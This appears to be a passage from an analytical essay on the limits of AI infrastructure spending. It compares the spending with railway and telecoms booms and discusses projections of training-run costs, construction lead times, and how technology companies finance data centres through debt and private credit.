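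By the 1860s British investors distrusted ordinary railway shares, so promoters raised money through bonds, preference shares and hidden debts. The 1860s boom ended with the collapse of the finance house Overend, Gurney in 1866 and a second fall in railway shares in 1867. However, Odlyzko (2010) showed in *This time is different* that the 1830s boom paid investors more than government bonds did.

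Telecoms companies relied heavily on debt. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecoms boom to 1997 and the bust, which followed very inaccurate market forecasts, to 2000. According to the Richmond Fed, traffic grew more slowly than capacity, and carriers cut prices to win customers until their revenue no longer covered operating costs and debt repayments.

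Economists disagree about how much such busts damage the wider economy. Lenain and Paltridge's *After the Telecommunications Bubble* found that the telecoms companies' cutbacks had a relatively small effect on the economy as a whole. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, concluded that the canal, railway and internet booms ended in falls in investment that caused recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026).

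### Whether the railways set a better limit

These booms are closer precedents than the megaprojects, but taking the British peak of 7% to 10% of GDP as the new maximum would repeat the mistake of treating past spending as a limit. British railway investment fell because the lines earned less than their owners had hoped, so its peak is weak evidence of how much more Britain could have spent on profitable lines. Telecoms investment fell for much the same reason after reaching only 1.5%.

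AI equipment also wears out faster than railway track. American railways kept adding track until 1916, decades after their investment peaked, and most of the track they later abandoned had been in use for a long time. At the depreciation rate that Wachter and Wachter assume, maintaining the $1.7 trillion of equipment in their model would cost about $420 billion a year, or 1.3% of current GDP, without adding any capacity. AI spending would therefore be harder to sustain than railway spending at the same share of GDP.

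In *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, Li (2026) models why even rational investors overbuild. In the model, a new technology makes equipment more productive as companies install more of it, up to a limit they can discover only by building. If output rises as they hoped, they conclude that the limit is further away and invest again.

Each round of investment is larger than the last if every success makes investors think the technology is less likely to reach its limit within, say, the next 10% of improvement. Eventually they build past that limit, and the extra equipment earns less than the interest on its cost. Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve, notes that in early 2026 investment in equipment and intellectual property was only slightly below its 2000 peak of 11.5% of GDP, though that peak, like past budgets, is not necessarily a limit.

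Competition can push AI investment higher. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each company counts customers taken from rivals as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. In the main calculation, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. This rises to about three times as much when lower prices attract few extra customers.

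On this account, the limit depends on the technology and its market, so it cannot be calculated from past budgets. Companies would know they had passed it if new data centres earned less per dollar spent than earlier ones, even after customers had had time to adopt what they offered.

### What a national project would buy

Some forecasters still use megaproject shares to ask what a government could achieve. Berg and Ho imagined an American project that spent between 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP a year, or $122 billion to $244 billion at the time, for three years. It would also take over private companies' AI computers. At the higher level, they calculate the largest training run as follows:

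- Four-fifths of the money goes on hardware, or about $195 billion a year.
- In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second. This improves by 30% a year, so the three years together buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years of spending at the first year's prices.
- The hardware therefore has a top speed of about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of that speed. Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed.

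Multiplying these gives about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, around 240 times what Grok 4 used. Spending 0.4% of GDP would give half as many. A second method, which projects Nvidia's sales and pools the chips, gives 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. The headline estimate of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> lies between the two. Berg and Ho thought the project could finish such a run by the end of 2027. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. They thought the government could supply this by giving the project priority over other users.

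Private spending has since passed this level. The project would cost $732 billion over three years, while the five companies that Wachter and Wachter follow were on course to spend over $1.1 trillion in 2025 and 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies that Fitzgerald tracks spent nearly as much as the larger version of the project would in a year.

No company has done a run of this size, because the chips belong to several owners who use them for many purposes. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American computing would multiply the resources of the largest project by four or five even if total spending stayed the same. The run would cost far less than the programme. If hardware loses 28% of its value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, a 100-day run would use up roughly $35 billion to $45 billion of the hardware's value. That is about twice Carey's private ceiling and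 less than a quarter of the government ceiling.

A share of GDP is used here as a budget for a plan. It would become a limit if Congress refused to fund more even though the project could still buy more chips and electricity.

### The cost of the largest training system

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding will limit the hardware that one company can assemble for training. The projection starts from three systems:

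| Year | System | Speed, in operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $22 billion to $28 billion |

The largest system's speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, and its cost rises 2.35-fold a year. If that continues, the largest system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 cost "borderline plausible" and thinks the 2030 cost probably can't happen unless AI becomes much more capable first.

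Once funding stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until around 2050.

Nesov also doubts that developers would have enough text to make use of such systems. By one estimate in the post, a model trained on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Developers could repeat text or train on video, but the extra compute would be less valuable if this data were less useful than new text.

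One commenter derived the same growth from chip supply instead of money. Each year, chips improve 1.35-fold, factories produce 1.65 times as many AI chips, and the share of them used by the largest run grows 1.5-fold. Multiplying these gives a little over 3.3. Only the growth in that share has to stop completely, so the commenter expected compute to keep growing about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. Nesov replied that lower profits for chipmakers could cut prices, but that this would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

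Nesov's figures are for a whole system, as Aschenbrenner's were. A training run of three and a half months uses up about 8% of a system's value, so it would cost roughly $11 billion on the 2028 system and $60 billion on the 2030 one. The $11 billion run is below Carey's private ceiling. The full 2030 system, at $770 billion, would cost slightly more than the four largest spenders planned to invest in total in 2026. At the current cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, that sum would buy about 20 gigawatts.

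Unlike the earlier ceilings, this one depends on AI's commercial results. Nesov expects funding to stop rising around 2029 if AI has not become a "transformative commercial success" by then, and gives no fixed limit if it has. If the cost of the largest systems levelled off while chips and power were still available, that would suggest funding had reached this limit.

### How long it takes to build

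More money does not immediately produce more computers. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
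| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to increase their spending a thousandfold at once. They prefer to pay for one step, see what the resulting products earn and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer as projects grow, because lead times rise by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing at over $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times move that date to about 2035.

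The delay could be shorter. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests of a model's economic value might let investors decide before its products have been on sale for long. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be half as large.

OpenAI's spending had not slowed by late 2026. It expected to spend about three times as much on computing that year as in 2025, well above 2.2-fold growth. But OpenAI rents most of its computers, so the cloud companies, which started building years earlier, face the wait first.

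There are some signs of delay among suppliers. In *AI in 2026*, Sequoia Capital investor Cahn noted that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its investment by only 10%. Cahn predicted a "Year of Delays" and suggested watching for companies that store new chips because they have nowhere to install them. Late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its 2026 plan, but by only 3%.

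If supply is the limit, companies have money they cannot spend on time, and chips and computing become more expensive. Lohn and Musser made a related argument about chip supply in 2022, which has held up better than their comparison with science budgets. However, lead times limit how fast spending can rise, not the level it finally reaches.

### Cash, debt and investors' patience

A company's free cash flow is the cash its operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the combined free cash flow of the five largest technology companies had turned negative by October 2026. *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter as minus $2.12 billion.

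Meta held over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), enough to cover such a shortfall for almost ten years. But if its yearly investment rose by another $100 billion and its operations brought in no more cash, the money would last about nine months. To prepare for this, Meta is creating a new class of shares that it can sell without weakening its founder's control, and it said in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

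Much of the money for AI already comes from outside the companies that use the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028. About $800 billion would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets.

Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre for Meta, shows how such deals work. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value. Meta will rent the site from 2029 in four-year periods. If it leaves early, it must make up any shortfall between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. The debt costs at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta's own bonds would have, but it does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

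The large cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which does not appear on their balance sheets, according to the credit rating agency Moody's. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". They let a company invest more than its reported debt would suggest and make it harder for lenders to see how much it already owes.

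These arrangements depend on expected profits. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged the risks to financial stability moderate at the start of 2026, but noted that share prices had risen much further than debt pricing seemed to justify. In October, Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after it reported strong sales and raised the lower end of its planned spending range. Phillips took this as a sign that investors were growing wary.

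Falling share prices are weak evidence that financing has become the limit. British railway investment rose for two years after shares began to fall, and companies that have signed long leases may also find it hard to cut spending quickly. It would be stronger evidence if lenders refused new loans or demanded much higher interest, and companies then cut their plans while suppliers had chips to spare. Chip prices would then fall, whereas a supply shortage would raise them. By late 2026 the largest spenders were planning further increases for 2027, and Microsoft had made the only notable cut, because of late deliveries.

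Unlike Carey's ceiling, a financing limit can rise or fall sharply. Good results give a company more cash and make lenders more willing to lend, while disappointing results reduce both at once. The limit also applies to a company's total spending, so a single training run could keep getting more expensive for some time after total investment stopped growing.

Weak demand could limit AI spending even if financing is plentiful. In one scenario in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, productivity stops rising because there is too little demand to justify more capacity. The first signs would be idle chips and falling prices for rented computing. According to *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026), the market had yet to settle how much existing capacity would be used, whether the data centres would generate enough cash, whether lenders would absorb the debt and whether the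 sites would get power.
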